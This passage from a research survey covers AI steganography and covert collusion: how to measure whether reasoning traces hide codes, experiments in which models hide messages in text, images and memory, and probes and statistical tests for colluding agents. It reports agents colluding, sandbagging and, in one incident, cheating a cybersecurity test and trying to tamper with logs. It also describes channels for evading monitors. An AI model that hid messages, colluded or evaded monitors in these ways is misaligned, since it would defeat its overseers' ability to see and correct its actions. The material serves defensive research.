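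The test also misses hidden content that does not help with the problems. If a model used its maths traces to keep a coded note that it was probably being tested, removing the note would not lower maths scores. A code that the model used only occasionally would also be hard to detect, because with 500 test problems and scores near 50%, chance alone typically shifts the difference between two copies' scores by about three percentage points.

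### Measuring who benefits from a trace

Anwar and colleagues prefer their own comparison between a suspected receiver and a trusted model that does not know the code. They call the trusted model the sentinel, and the difference in benefit the steganographic gap. The developer gives both models a task, first without the trace and then with it. For each model, the improvement is

I = U(with trace) − U(without trace)

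U is the best average score the model can achieve, such as its accuracy. The steganographic gap and its normalised form are then

Δ = I_receiver − I_sentinel

normalised Δ = Δ / I_receiver

Suppose both models solve 40% of the problems without the trace. With it, the receiver solves 80% and the sentinel 50%. The receiver gains 40 percentage points and the sentinel 10, so the gap is 30 points. Dividing this by the receiver's gain gives a normalised gap of 30/40, or 0.75, so three quarters of the benefit was available only to the receiver.

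In the experiments on reasoning traces, both models had to answer without writing any reasoning of their own. Otherwise, a capable model might solve the problem from scratch and the trace would make no difference.

The gap measures usable information, which is information that improves a particular reader's performance. An encrypted trace contains as much information as the original by Shannon's measure, but a reader without the key cannot use it. The gap can therefore reveal even a perfectly secure code, as long as the receiver uses the message.

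The gap also depends on the value of the hidden information, not its quantity. One hidden bit indicating whether the receiver should accept a loan can produce a large gap, while a long hidden message irrelevant to the task produces none. The method therefore suits very small messages, which the detectors in earlier sections handled worst.

### Experiments with known codes

Current models have only a limited ability to hide reasoning, so Anwar and colleagues created their own codes. In the simplest experiment, the receiver saw an ordinary trace while the sentinel saw a copy with some words in a basic letter-substitution cipher. The normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no enciphered words to 1 when the whole trace was in cipher. This confirms that the formula behaves sensibly, though the researchers had built in the difference between the two readers.

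In the coin-flip experiment mentioned earlier, one model used "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. Another added "East" and "West", giving it two code words for each outcome. With a sentinel that had learned no code, the normalised gap was 0.70 for the two-word code and 0.92 for the four-word code. When the model with the two-word code acted as sentinel for the four-word code, the gap fell to 0.29, so it could use most of the information despite having learned only half the code words.

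A sentinel can also work out a simple code if it reasons for long enough. When the researchers made other sentinels reason for longer about traces in the two-word code, the gap shrank, and the sentinels stated the meanings of "Sun" and "Moon" more often. A developer can therefore let the sentinel reason for longer to check whether a gap comes from a code that a monitor could read with more time.

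In a more realistic experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 2,000 to 6,000 traces written in a cipher that replaces pairs of letters. The model then had to write a program that misbehaved on one secret input, and to plan this in its enciphered trace. The sentinels tried to recover that input from the trace. The gap widened steadily as GPT-4.1 was trained more on the cipher. It was smaller when the sentinel was another version of GPT-4.1 than when it was a version of GPT-5. This may be because related models behave similarly and can partly read each other's codes, or because the newer models had stricter safeguards.

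In another case, the method correctly found no gap. The researchers trained a model to describe loan applicants in a favourable or unfavourable tone depending on their nationality. The trained model and an untrained sentinel both predicted the loan decision from the summary about 88% of the time. The tone carried information, but anyone could read it. A gap of zero therefore does not mean that a model is behaving well, since this one was discriminating by nationality and a developer would have needed another test to discover that.

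Such an open code may later become private. Anwar and colleagues cite earlier work on the same loan task, in which a model first signalled through tone and, after much more training, switched to a code that an untrained model could not use. A developer who runs the test only once, early in training, could miss this change.

### Checking whether a paraphraser worked

A developer can also use the steganographic gap to check whether a paraphraser has removed a code. The table gives the gap in percentage points for the six ways of hiding nationality, before and after paraphrasing. The sentinel had learned to judge loan applications from 1,500 ordinary summaries.

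| Where the model hid nationality | Original | After mild paraphrase | After aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital or lower-case headings | 52 | 51 | 13 |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 34 | 29 | 8 |
| "Employment" or "job" | 28 | 12 | −32 |
| Active or passive voice | 27 | −23 | −21 |
| Neutral summary or invented risk categories | 48 | 47 | 42 |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 28 | 29 | 30 |

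A gap that stays the same means the code survived. A negative gap means the sentinel did better than the receiver. For example, once the paraphraser had removed the code in active and passive sentences, the receiver could only guess, while the sentinel could still use the applicant's finances. When the code used the words "employment" and "job", the receiver did worse than guessing after aggressive paraphrasing, perhaps because the rewrites often swapped one word for the other.

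Part of the 52-point gap for the summaries with coded headings came from unfamiliar writing rather than the code. These summaries were long and cautious, unlike the short lists the sentinel had learned from, and it accepted nearly every application. When the researchers had it rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, which would reduce the gap to about 35 points.

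The same remedy did not work for the invented risk categories. Those summaries warned of problems with credit history or collateral, which the applications had not mentioned. The receiver had learned to ignore these warnings, but they misled the sentinel. Anwar and colleagues therefore think the larger gap was genuine.

### What the comparison requires

To measure the gap, a developer must give both models the same trace and observe their responses without real-world consequences. This is easy with reasoning traces, because the developer can replay them in an isolated test environment. The hidden information must also affect the receiver's behaviour during the test, so the gap could be zero if a model stored an instruction for use weeks later.

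The choice of task matters just as much, because a test on one task can miss a gap that another reveals. In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues put the words of some maths traces into a cipher but left the numbers unchanged. The sentinel could still use the numbers to find the answer, so there was almost no gap on the maths problems. The researchers had also inserted remarks in some traces saying that the model knew it was being evaluated. When the task was to identify these traces, the gap grew sharply as they enciphered more of the words.

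A developer could run a set of tasks, each based on a specific threat. For a coding agent, the tasks might test whether the trace helps a reader find a security flaw in the program, predict which tests the agent will bypass, or tell whether the agent suspects it is being evaluated. Each task needs correct answers to score against, which may be hard to obtain for a model's suspicions or plans.

It may also be hard to find a suitable sentinel. If the sentinel is less capable than the receiver, it may fail to follow a difficult but open argument, and the developer will see a gap even though there is no code. A weak sentinel can also hide a code, because it may gain more from the readable parts of a trace than a receiver that hardly needed them. Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several sentinels of different abilities. A gap that persists with very capable sentinels is stronger evidence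 of a code. A laboratory testing its most capable model may not have an equally capable one that it trusts, so the result could be ambiguous for the models it worries about most.

A model that recognised the test might also perform badly on purpose, to make the trace seem less useful. Ignoring the trace altogether would look suspicious, so the model would have to match its performance to that of a sentinel whose ability it does not know. A developer can make this harder by keeping the choice of sentinel secret or by using several. Poor prompting can distort the result even if neither model is deceptive. The measured gap between them will be too large if the sentinel performs below its real ability, and too small if the receiver does.

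### Whether models can reason in code

A developer can also ask a model to hide its reasoning. If the model cannot do so when asked, it is less likely to be doing so unprompted.

*Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could hide messages from a monitor in their output. Under ordinary conditions, the models could not hide even a short message. They succeeded when they had a scratchpad the monitor did not read and could agree on a code in advance.

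In a study published in February 2026, Karpov tested 28 models from six families in more than 10,000 trials. Each model had to answer an everyday question, such as whether to drink coffee before or after breakfast, while secretly counting. The first letter of each sentence stood for a digit, and the digits had to form a sequence such as 12, 15, 18, 21. Where possible, Karpov turned off the models' internal reasoning so they had to count in the visible text. Karpov reasoned that a model that cannot count in code cannot do more complicated reasoning in code.

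Claude Opus 4.5 did best. The table shows how its results changed with the number of digits.

| Digits to hide | Numbers correct | Whole sequence correct |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92% | 54% |
| 8 | 78% | 54% |
| 16 | 29% | 0% |
| 26 | 19% | 0% |

The 92% average gives partial credit. The model hid the complete four-digit sequence only about half the time, which is still far above the chance rate of about one in 100,000. These scores measure whether the code was correct, not whether a monitor would have noticed it.

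In a harder test, Karpov asked five models to solve a hidden maths problem while encoding the steps in an answer to another question. All 83 trials failed. GPT-5.2 gave the right answer twice, but its encoding did not work, so it had probably solved the problem internally. With so few trials, the true success rate could be as high as about 4%.

Karpov concluded that agents did not yet need monitoring for steganography but that developers should keep testing for it. The average score over all lengths rose with each generation, from 43% for Claude Opus 4 to 45% for Opus 4.1 and 55% for Opus 4.5.

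Refusals make such scores harder to interpret. The GPT-5 models scored lower than GPT-4.1 but also refused more often. In six of 644 trials, GPT-5.2 refused to hide anything but then partly complied. A developer who wants to know what a model can do should test a version that has not been trained to refuse. Anthropic already uses such versions in its tests for dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) introduced a test of how well models can control their own reasoning traces and found that frontier reasoning models did poorly. OpenAI considers this reassuring because a model that has trouble shaping its trace should also have trouble hiding things from a monitor that reads it.

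### Messages hidden in images

Both studies predate the models of autumn 2026. In *How does Fable 5.1 hide messages in images?*, Kezin, 13ryanC and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on 50 short messages. They asked it to hide each message in an ordinary-looking picture and let it choose the method. The model drew the pictures by writing code that specifies the position, size and colour of every shape.

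In 33 of the 50 pictures, the model represented letters by height. The most common scene was a city at night, with one building for each letter and taller buildings for letters later in the alphabet. Another picture showed a lake under 40 stars, whose heights spelled "The monster acts on the moonshine module". With 26 letters and a space available, 40 characters can carry about 190 bits, more than enough for a 128-bit encryption key.

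The researchers then showed the finished pictures, without the drawing code, to models that had no information about the method. A new session of Fable 5.1 recovered 39 of the 50 messages and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recovered 44, as Dellinger (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI Hid a Secret Message in the Stars*. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Unlike the models in the 2025 study, the sender and receiver did not need to agree on a code beforehand. Two copies of a model may choose the same hiding places because they had the same training. But GPT-6 Astra, from a different company, read the pictures at least as well as Fable did. If Astra were the sentinel and Fable the receiver, the steganographic gap would be Fable's 39 out of 50 minus Astra's 44, or −10 percentage points. By that measure, any capable model that looked for these codes could read them.

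The decoding models knew to look for a message and could measure the pictures with programming tools. Dellinger mentions a user who needed quite leading prompts to get either model to notice the message in the stars. A monitor that only checks whether a picture seems harmless would probably miss such a message, so an operator would have to tell it to search for one.

Hiding a finished message is also easier than reasoning in a code. Fable received each message in advance and worked at its highest reasoning setting, so it could plan the picture before drawing it. A monitor with access to that reasoning would presumably have seen the plan. The image test shows that a frontier model can invent a code and that another model can read it, but it doesn't show that either could solve a maths problem with its reasoning hidden in a picture.

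Researchers are still looking for better ways to measure whether a model is capable of encoded reasoning. *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects* (Shiromani and colleagues, 4 December 2026) proposes inferring this capability from transfer learning, the way training on one task changes performance on another. The result would help a developer decide how far to rely on a model's traces.

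### Training models to write informative traces

If a test suggests that a model's traces have become less useful to monitors, the developer can try further training. Rewarding the model for satisfying a monitor is risky because the model may learn to deceive that monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that uses neither a monitor nor labelled examples. It rewards traces that have high mutual information with the model's own output, meaning the trace makes the output easier to predict.

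The researchers tried this on three models whose traces had become harder to monitor. One had learned to shorten its reasoning, another had been trained against a monitor, and the third had been trained on artificial documents. Monitoring improved in all three cases. The method also made monitors and probes better at predicting unsafe responses in models whose traces had not deteriorated.

This training does not rule out a code. Mutual information, as mathematically defined, does not depend on who can understand the trace, so a coded trace can have as much of it with the answer as a readable one. A developer who uses the method still has reason to measure the steganographic gap afterwards, to check that a trusted model can also use the more informative traces.

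## Secret coordination between agents run by different organisations

A developer testing its own model can replay the model's reasoning traces and inspect its weights, but when agents belong to different companies, nobody has that access to all of them. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, gives the example of a procurement platform where rival suppliers use AI agents to bid for contracts. Some of the agents could secretly agree on who wins each contract and at what price, so the buyer would pay too much.

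Agents bidding for eight rival suppliers would need only three bits (log₂ 8) to tell each other which supplier should win. An agent could send those bits through its phrasing, the timing of its bid or the order in which it looks up past prices, and every bid would still look proper. The agents would need a shared code, which their operators could supply. Copies of the same model might also settle on one without help.

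Each supplier can inspect its own agent but not its rivals', and a supplier that profits from the scheme has no reason to report it. The platform's operator can see bids, messages, timing and any tool calls that pass through its systems, as well as who won and at what price. It cannot see the agents' weights, activations or private instructions, or anything the agents exchange elsewhere.

### Comparing activations across agents

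Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, tested what a monitor could do with every agent's activations. The team, based mainly at Oxford, built a benchmark called NARCBench. In its training scenarios, four copies of a model form a committee that chooses between two options, such as which of two patients should receive a liver. In the collusion runs, two agents have instructions to push for the worse option, and they plan together in a private channel before the public discussion. The researchers ran 50 scenarios with and without collusion, and kept the 36 collusion runs in which both agents coordinated and voted as planned.

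They trained a linear probe to distinguish colluders' activations from those of honest agents. The probe gives each agent a score, and the monitor needs a rule for turning four scores into a verdict on the group. One rule takes the highest score. Another, Deception Split, compares the two highest scores with the two lowest:

split = (s₁ + s₂)/2 − (s₃ + s₄)/2

Scores of 3.0, 2.6, 0.4 and 0.2 give a split of 2.5. This rule assumes exactly two colluders, but a real monitor would not have that information. A third rule, Activation Alignment, measures how similar the agents' activations are and does not use the scores. The other two rules use trained classifiers.

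The researchers then applied the probes, without retraining, to two new sets of tasks. One had 72 runs covering six other kinds of work, including code review and stock recommendations. The other had 40 runs of blackjack, and in half of them one agent counted cards and signalled the count to a partner through ordinary table talk. The table shows the lowest and highest AUROC among the five rules.

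| Model | Other kinds of work | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.56–0.72 | 0.40–0.99 |

The blackjack result is impressive because the conversation contained so few signs of collusion. Claude Sonnet, reading just the transcripts, detected only 11 of the 20 collusion runs, even after seeing examples from the probes' training data.

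However, the best rule varied. On GPT-OSS's blackjack games, Activation Alignment scored 0.99 and Deception Split 0.40. On Qwen's other kinds of work, Deception Split scored 0.88 and Activation Alignment 0.48. Whoever runs the monitor has to choose a rule in advance, so the low scores matter as much as the high ones.

The probes also missed many cases at a strict threshold. On the other kinds of tasks with Llama, the best rule caught only 38% of the collusion runs at a false-positive rate of 1%. That figure is rough, because one false alarm among the 36 honest runs would already give a rate of 2.8%. With eight Qwen agents and two colluders, no rule scored above 0.64 on these tasks, though blackjack detection stayed near 1.00.

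Collusion that nobody had asked for was even harder to detect. In a set-up borrowed from another team, two agents had to approve or reject each other's work, but a software fault kept them from seeing enough of it to judge. Rose and colleagues counted at least one agent as colluding in 229 of 480 rounds, though they acknowledge that the agents may have judged badly rather than colluded on purpose. Three of the five detection rules scored between 0.49 and 0.51, and the other two scored 0.64 and 0.73.

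### Detecting the instruction or the decision

In NARCBench's scenarios, every colluding agent had been told to collude and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore do well by detecting the instruction, regardless of what the agent decided to do. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) tested this by reusing the 50 committee scenarios and adding agents that received the instruction but refused it.

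A probe trained by NARCBench's method could not tell agents that colluded from agents that refused (AUROC 0.46). When Mohsin and Rahman added refusers to the training data, the AUROC rose to 1.00. It fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction and the private messages and ran the same public messages through the model again, so the probe had still relied mostly on the removed text.

After the vote, a simple rule that flags any vote for the colluders' target option scored 0.990 without a probe. Before the vote, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the original NARCBench probe caught 7% of collusion attempts and the improved probe caught 86%. In 57% of attempts, no colluder had yet argued publicly for the target option, so a text monitor had little to detect.

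A probe that detects instructions could still help in the procurement case, because the platform cannot see the suppliers' prompts. But it might also flag a supplier whose agent was invited to collude and refused. Mohsin and Rahman trained another probe on agents that all received the same prompt and chose for themselves whether to join. Its best version caught 45% of attempts at the 1% rate, and giving it more examples did not help.

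The suppliers would also have to let someone record their agents' activations. If several of them rented models from the same AI company, that company could record them, but it would need to know which customers' agents were bidding against one another. Rose and colleagues list monitoring by the provider as a realistic use. Mohsin and Rahman cite an experiment in which an attack split across several copies of a model got past monitors that checked one copy at a time, unless the defender knew which copies belonged together.

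### Testing whether messages predict the winner

A platform that can't access the agents' activations can look for patterns across many auctions. *Audit the Whisper*, Om Tailor's 2025 method, combines several such tests. According to Ghanem, it relies on the statistical dependence between agents' outputs and outcomes over repeated runs, but it covers only a fixed family of codes, and its test agents had no tools. Ghanem proposes a broader detector that also uses timing and tool calls, and a sender that keeps changing its code to evade the detector, but has not yet published measurements.

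One measure of the dependence between a feature of the messages, X, and an outcome, Y, is their mutual information:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Suppose bidders post questions about each contract where rivals can read them. Supplier A greets the buyer in half of its questions, and supplier B wins half of the contracts. If B wins equally often with and without the greeting, the mutual information between the greeting and B's result is zero. It is 0.53 bits if B wins 90% of contracts when A includes the greeting and 10% when A leaves it out. The monitor can measure this without knowing the code in advance or why the greeting matters.

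With only 20 auctions, the estimate would average about 0.04 bits even if there were no real connection. A real connection can also have an innocent explanation. For example, A might greet the buyer only when asking about large contracts, which B is best equipped to win, so the platform should compare auctions of similar size.

The second test shuffles the agents' identities. Suppose four suppliers compete in 40 auctions, and the first one to look up past prices wins 22 of them. The monitor randomly reassigns the look-ups among the suppliers in each auction, counts again, and repeats this thousands of times. On average, the first supplier to look up prices now wins 10 auctions, with a standard deviation of 2.7. The original result is therefore

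z = (22 − 10) / 2.7 ≈ 4.4

standard deviations above the shuffled average. Chance would produce a count of 22 or more about once in 20,000 attempts. Because the pattern disappears after shuffling, it must depend on which supplier made the first look-up.

That dependence does not prove collusion, since the supplier that most wants a contract may both research it first and bid lowest. The platform might also find such a pattern by chance if it searched 20,000 possible signals. Ghanem's detector sets its alarm threshold using runs known to be honest, but a real platform may not know which of its past auctions were honest.

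### How weak a signal the monitor can detect

Ghanem argues that below some rate of hidden communication, no detector that relies on outside behaviour can do better than chance. The argument starts from the relative entropy ε between honest and collusive behaviour, the same measure that Cachin used. For any test,

detection rate ≤ false-positive rate + √(ε/2)

with ε in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If ε is 0.005 and the false-positive rate is 1%, the monitor can catch at most 6% of cases. If it sees only a quarter of the colluders' messages, the limit falls to about 3.5%. Tools make detection harder because they give agents more places to hide a signal, so each place needs less distortion.

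The inequality is standard mathematics, but it applies to a fixed amount of evidence. Over 100 independent auctions, ε would grow from 0.005 to 0.5 and the limit would rise from 6% to 51%. A slow but imperfect code may therefore become detectable over time, as may very slow leaks of other kinds. Ghanem warns that agents can exploit a monitor that starts afresh each session by spreading a message over several, and suggests linking each agent's records through a stable identifier.

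The platform can also give agents fewer places to hide signals. Ghanem notes that strict input formats leave less room for hidden signals in tool calls. A procurement platform could accept bids only in fixed fields and release them all at once in random order. It would still have to pass on the price, whose last two digits can carry up to 6.6 bits. Requiring round prices would remove most of that capacity.

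### Measuring who gains

Even if colluding agents hide their messages perfectly, they cannot profit without changing who wins or what the buyer pays. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) developed an auditing method based on such effects. They gave groups of agents cooperative tasks, such as allocating software jobs or arranging hospital transfers, in which the researchers could calculate the value of every possible choice.

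An agent's regret is the reward it missed by not making its best choice, given what the others did. The coalition's advantage is

advantage = average regret of non-members − average regret of members

If members miss 2 points each and non-members miss 10, the advantage is 8. GPT-5.4 also rated the conversations for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel and compared the results with runs in which all agents shared a public channel. They tested 19 models, first with no instruction to collude and then with an instruction to maximise the pair's joint reward.

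| Models showing an increase | No instruction to collude | Instruction to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Any gain in coalition advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Collusion rating up by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues interpret the first column as hidden collusion, which affects the agents' actions but barely shows in their conversation. The count alone is weak evidence for this interpretation. If the private channel had no effect, about half of the models would show some gain by chance, and 11 or more would do so about a third of the time. The researchers also say they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of an extra channel. In their example of a private message sent without the instruction, one agent claims a job and suggests avoiding duplicates, which is ordinary teamwork.

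The stronger finding is that agents' messages often do not match their actions. Some agents planned in their messages to collude, then chose actions that did not favour the pair. Across models, the coalition's advantage and the collusion rating were weakly negatively correlated, so an auditor who checks only one could miss cases the other would reveal.

Regret would be harder to calculate on a procurement platform. *Colosseum* assumes that the auditor knows the value of each choice and which agents belong to the coalition, but a buyer does not know its suppliers' true costs. The buyer could compare winning prices with an independent estimate, or check whether the same firms take turns winning. High prices alone would not prove a secret agreement. In a 2024 study cited by Rose and colleagues, pricing agents settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude.

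### Messages left in an agent's memory

Agents that meet in many auctions also need a way to remember their code. Many agents have a memory, where software stores notes from earlier sessions and retrieves those that seem relevant. *StegoMemory* (Mukhopadhyay and Nair, 2026) tested whether this memory could carry a hidden message from one session to another. Each model did a harmless task, such as recording a user's preferences, while following a second instruction to hide an invented password or key in its response. The usual software then saved the response to memory. In a later session, the software retrieved the note in response to an ordinary question, and a program tried to decode it.

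They ran 14,000 trials with 13 models and seven ways of hiding text, including synonyms, capital letters and look-alike characters.

| Stage | Share of all trials |
|---|---|
| The response contained the hidden message | 41.2% |
| The message survived the writing of the memory | 29.8% |
| The receiver recovered at least an approximate message | 25.4% |
| The receiver recovered the exact message | 20.1% |

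In 14.4% of all trials, the exact message got through, the model completed its ordinary task and a safety monitor classified the exchange as harmless. The figure for the first stage is somewhat uncertain, because another breakdown in the paper lists 56.0% of responses as correctly encoded.

The largest loss after encoding came when the software wrote the memory, a step that destroyed more than a quarter of the messages. For 12 of the 13 models, writing destroyed a larger share of messages than retrieval did. Mukhopadhyay and Nair conclude that the rules for writing memories currently protect agents better than attempts to detect hidden text do.

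This makes the writing step a good place to intervene. The software could replace look-alike characters, standardise capital letters and store facts in fixed fields instead of keeping the model's wording. A paraphraser could rewrite notes that need full sentences, and its delay would matter less because no user is waiting for the note. None of this requires access to the model's weights. As with other paraphrasing, a message could still survive in which facts the model chooses to store.

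*StegoMemory* tested one agent's memory across sessions, not a memory store shared by rival firms. A procurement platform controls any bidding history that all the suppliers' agents consult, so it could limit each entry to the date, price and winner. But it doesn't control the suppliers' private memories, where their agents could keep a code from one auction to the next.

### Open channels that nobody watches

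Agents need not disguise their messages if they can write to a place that nobody monitors. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined such a case, in which OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face over several days. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff members to OpenAI to investigate with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

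According to Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents, each supposedly isolated in its own environment, used the board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, they had found a general way to cheat on a cybersecurity test. They then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept the cheat, and tried to tamper with logs.

These agents all ran at one company, which had far more access to them than a procurement platform has to its suppliers' agents. Rose and colleagues describe the agents' channels as unmonitored, so even a perfect detector for hidden messages would not have helped if it had checked only approved channels. An operator should therefore list every place where one agent can write and another can read, including shared files, logs and memory, and close or monitor each one. In *Colosseum*, auditing the private channel significantly reduced collusion.

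A procurement platform can do this only on its own systems. If the suppliers' agents can also reach the open internet, they could agree on a winner on a public website and then submit bids that contain no hidden messages. The platform's only evidence of collusion would then be the prices and the pattern of winners.

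## Which party can deploy which defence

Each party that might stop a hidden message sees only part of the process. A procurement platform, for example, can watch only its own systems. Three of the eight defences require only text, so anyone who handles a response before it reaches the reader can paraphrase it, score it with a detector such as StegoGuard-LM, or remove invisible characters and links. Probing a downloaded model requires its weights and a trusted model for comparison. Replay checks and the running score for slow leaks require the weights, the seeds and a complete log of what the servers sent. A developer testing reasoning traces needs the full traces and, for the paraphrase-and-distil method, the base model. Detecting collusion between rival companies' agents requires records from all of them.

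The table sets out who has this access. Its last column is a judgement based on each party's position.

| Party | What it can see | What it can run | What that costs | Why it might not bother |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Weights, training data, full reasoning traces | Trace tests, probes, paraphrasing in training or after release | Training extra copies of a model, building test tasks | A bad result could delay a release, and outsiders cannot repeat the test |
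| Server operator | Prompts, responses, seeds, network traffic | Caps on outgoing data, logging, replay on separate machines | Up to a third of the computing used to write the responses | The theft may never happen, and false alarms take up staff time |
| Model hub | Uploaded files, often including the original model | Malware scans, backdoor scans, probes | Computing time for every upload | Free downloads earn little, and a clean result could look like a guarantee |
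| Application provider | Prompts, retrieved documents, displayed answers | Character filters, link and image rules, detectors, paraphrasing | Missing images and links, slower or less accurate answers | Users notice a missing feature more than a prevented leak |
| Organisation using the model | Its own secrets, what it publishes, and the weights if it hosts the model | Planted fake secrets, probes on hosted models, rewording before publication | Specialist staff | It assumes the supplier has checked |
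| Operator of shared agent infrastructure | Messages, tool calls, timing and outcomes on its own systems | Fixed message formats, shuffling tests, audits of who gains | Less flexible agents, long-term records | It may earn its fees even if customers overpay |
| Security researchers | Public products and open weights | Attacks on live products, tests of published defences | Time and legal risk | Vendors may reject the report |
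| Standards bodies and regulators | What companies report or hand over | Test methods, reporting duties, inspections, fines | Slow negotiation, compliance work for companies | Few known incidents, and other risks look more urgent |

### Who checks the server

An intruder can falsify a server's own reports, so replay has to run on separate machines. If a developer rents its servers from a cloud company, the developer is the natural party to run the replay, since it already has the weights and would bear the loss if someone stole them. If the developer owns the servers, a separate team could run the replay, but the developer would still be checking itself.

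An outside auditor would be more independent than the company but would need access to the weights, and giving it a copy would create another target for thieves. Instead, the auditor could pick responses from the log at random and watch the company replay them on an isolated machine. It could also ask the company to hide a known message in a few responses, without warning the monitoring team, and check whether the team detects it.

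Special hardware offers partial help. The European Commission's (2025) code of practice for general-purpose AI models includes "trusted execution environments" among its security measures. These are sealed areas of a processor that can prove which software they are running. This proof would expose an intruder who replaced the serving software but might not expose one who exploited a bug in the approved version, so a provider would still have reason to replay responses.

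### Downloaded models

When a hospital runs a downloaded model on its own computers, the developer never sees the responses. This protects patients' privacy but also means that nobody who knows how the model was trained is watching for leaks. The hospital could use probes, but it would need suitable comparison models and someone who could interpret the results.

A model hub could test a model once on behalf of everyone who downloads it, most of whom would probably never test it themselves. If the hub also stores the model that the publisher claims to have started from, it could compare the two sets of weights to check that claim. It could publish its results with a digital fingerprint of the file, so that users can confirm they have the version the hub tested. These checks would not reliably catch a model trained to evade probes, and the results would no longer apply once somebody fine-tuned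 the model again.

### Paraphrasing and provenance marks

An application provider that paraphrases responses can run into a legal problem, because paraphrasing can remove marks that the law requires. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can detect. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

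The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes how to comply. Plain text has nowhere to attach a label, so signatories must put an imperceptible watermark in any free-form text longer than 200 tokens. The code is voluntary, but Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* reports that around 190 organisations had signed it by 31 July. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* explains that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, had judged the code adequate earlier that month. Companies that do not sign must justify their own methods to the authorities.

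A text watermark hides a signal in the choice of words, much as a covert sender does. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) classes watermarking as a special case of steganography. Rinberg and colleagues place the two on one spectrum, where a watermark typically carries a single bit indicating whether the mark is present.

Paraphrasing that removes unlawful payloads can also remove lawful watermarks, because a paraphraser has no way to distinguish them. Anwar and colleagues instructed their aggressive paraphraser to remove synonym patterns and "any other channel that exploits the difference between meaning and form", which would include a watermark. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) measured the damage to one kind of watermark for mixture-of-experts models. After a model from another family paraphrased the watermarked texts, the paper's detector recognised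 only 34.9% of those from OLMoE and 57.0% of those from a DeepSeek model.

The code requires marks to survive paraphrasing as far as technically feasible. Progress towards that goal could weaken paraphrasing as a defence, because a sender could use the same techniques to protect a payload.

For now, the provider can avoid the conflict by paraphrasing first and watermarking afterwards. The code allows software to watermark finished text, and a provider could also use a paraphraser that watermarks its own output. Paraphrasing can still disrupt messages hidden in the original model's wording, though some may survive. But the watermarking software would then choose the final wording, so an intruder who controls it could add a payload that no later step would remove. The provider should secure that software as carefully as the paraphraser.

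Watermarking also complicates replay checks. If the watermark affects how the model picks tokens, the verifier has to apply the same watermark, including any secret key. If another program adds the watermark later, the verifier has to repeat that step. Otherwise, every watermarked word might look like tampering.

Signatories also promise not to sell or promote tools whose purpose is to circumvent the marks. A paraphraser that looks for hidden messages and then restores the mark has a different purpose. A product advertised as removing every hidden signal from AI text would be harder to justify, even if its maker intended it for security.

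The conflict does not arise for some of the text that most needs paraphrasing. Under the guidelines that the European Commission (2026) published in July, no mark is needed on reasoning traces, source code, very short outputs, or messages between agents that no person will see. A developer can therefore paraphrase traces, and a platform can rewrite agents' messages, without removing a mark the law requires. However, the Commission said when it released the guidelines that they would apply only after formal adoption at a later date.

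The marking duty also does little for users of downloaded models. The guidelines exempt open-source models that are not complete systems, although anyone who builds a system with one may still have to mark the system's output. Someone who runs a model locally can usually turn off its watermark.

### Logs and privacy

To replay a response, the verifier needs the user's prompt as well as the answer. Prompts may contain medical histories, legal advice or unpublished research, so a log kept to prevent leaks could itself expose sensitive information.

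The EU marking code also offers logs as an optional way to recognise text that a system produced. Signatories that use them must record only outputs, give users control over what is stored, and delete the records after use. The code expressly creates no general commitment to keep prompts. A log that meets these conditions could help show where a text came from, but a verifier could not use it for replay. A provider would need a separate security log with its own legal basis.

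The provider can reduce the risk by replaying each response promptly and then deleting the text. The running score for slow leaks depends only on whether each response contained a suspicious mismatch, so the provider could keep the score and discard the conversation. If the provider replays only a random sample, it still has to keep every response in the log until the verifier has drawn the sample, but the verifier could do this soon after the server sends the response.

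If the provider deletes the text of its responses, it cannot search them later for a newly discovered code. It also cannot regroup old evidence by customer or server after discovering how a thief worked, unless it kept those details with each result. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the mismatch records for a long time, full text for a few days, and the text of flagged responses until someone has investigated them. The provider could store the text on the verification server, which already needs strong protection because it holds the weights.

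Customers with especially sensitive data may reject even that. A hospital with a dedicated server could encrypt the log with its own key. It would then have to run the verification itself or give the verifier temporary access.

### Publishing attacks

A paper that shows how to make a model leak gives attackers a method. TrojanStego, for example, demonstrated a threat that its researchers had not seen in any deployed model, but it also gave other teams something to test defences on. The probes that detect leaking models grew out of that work. Withholding such papers would probably not stop capable attackers for long, because the theory of undetectable steganography has been public for decades.

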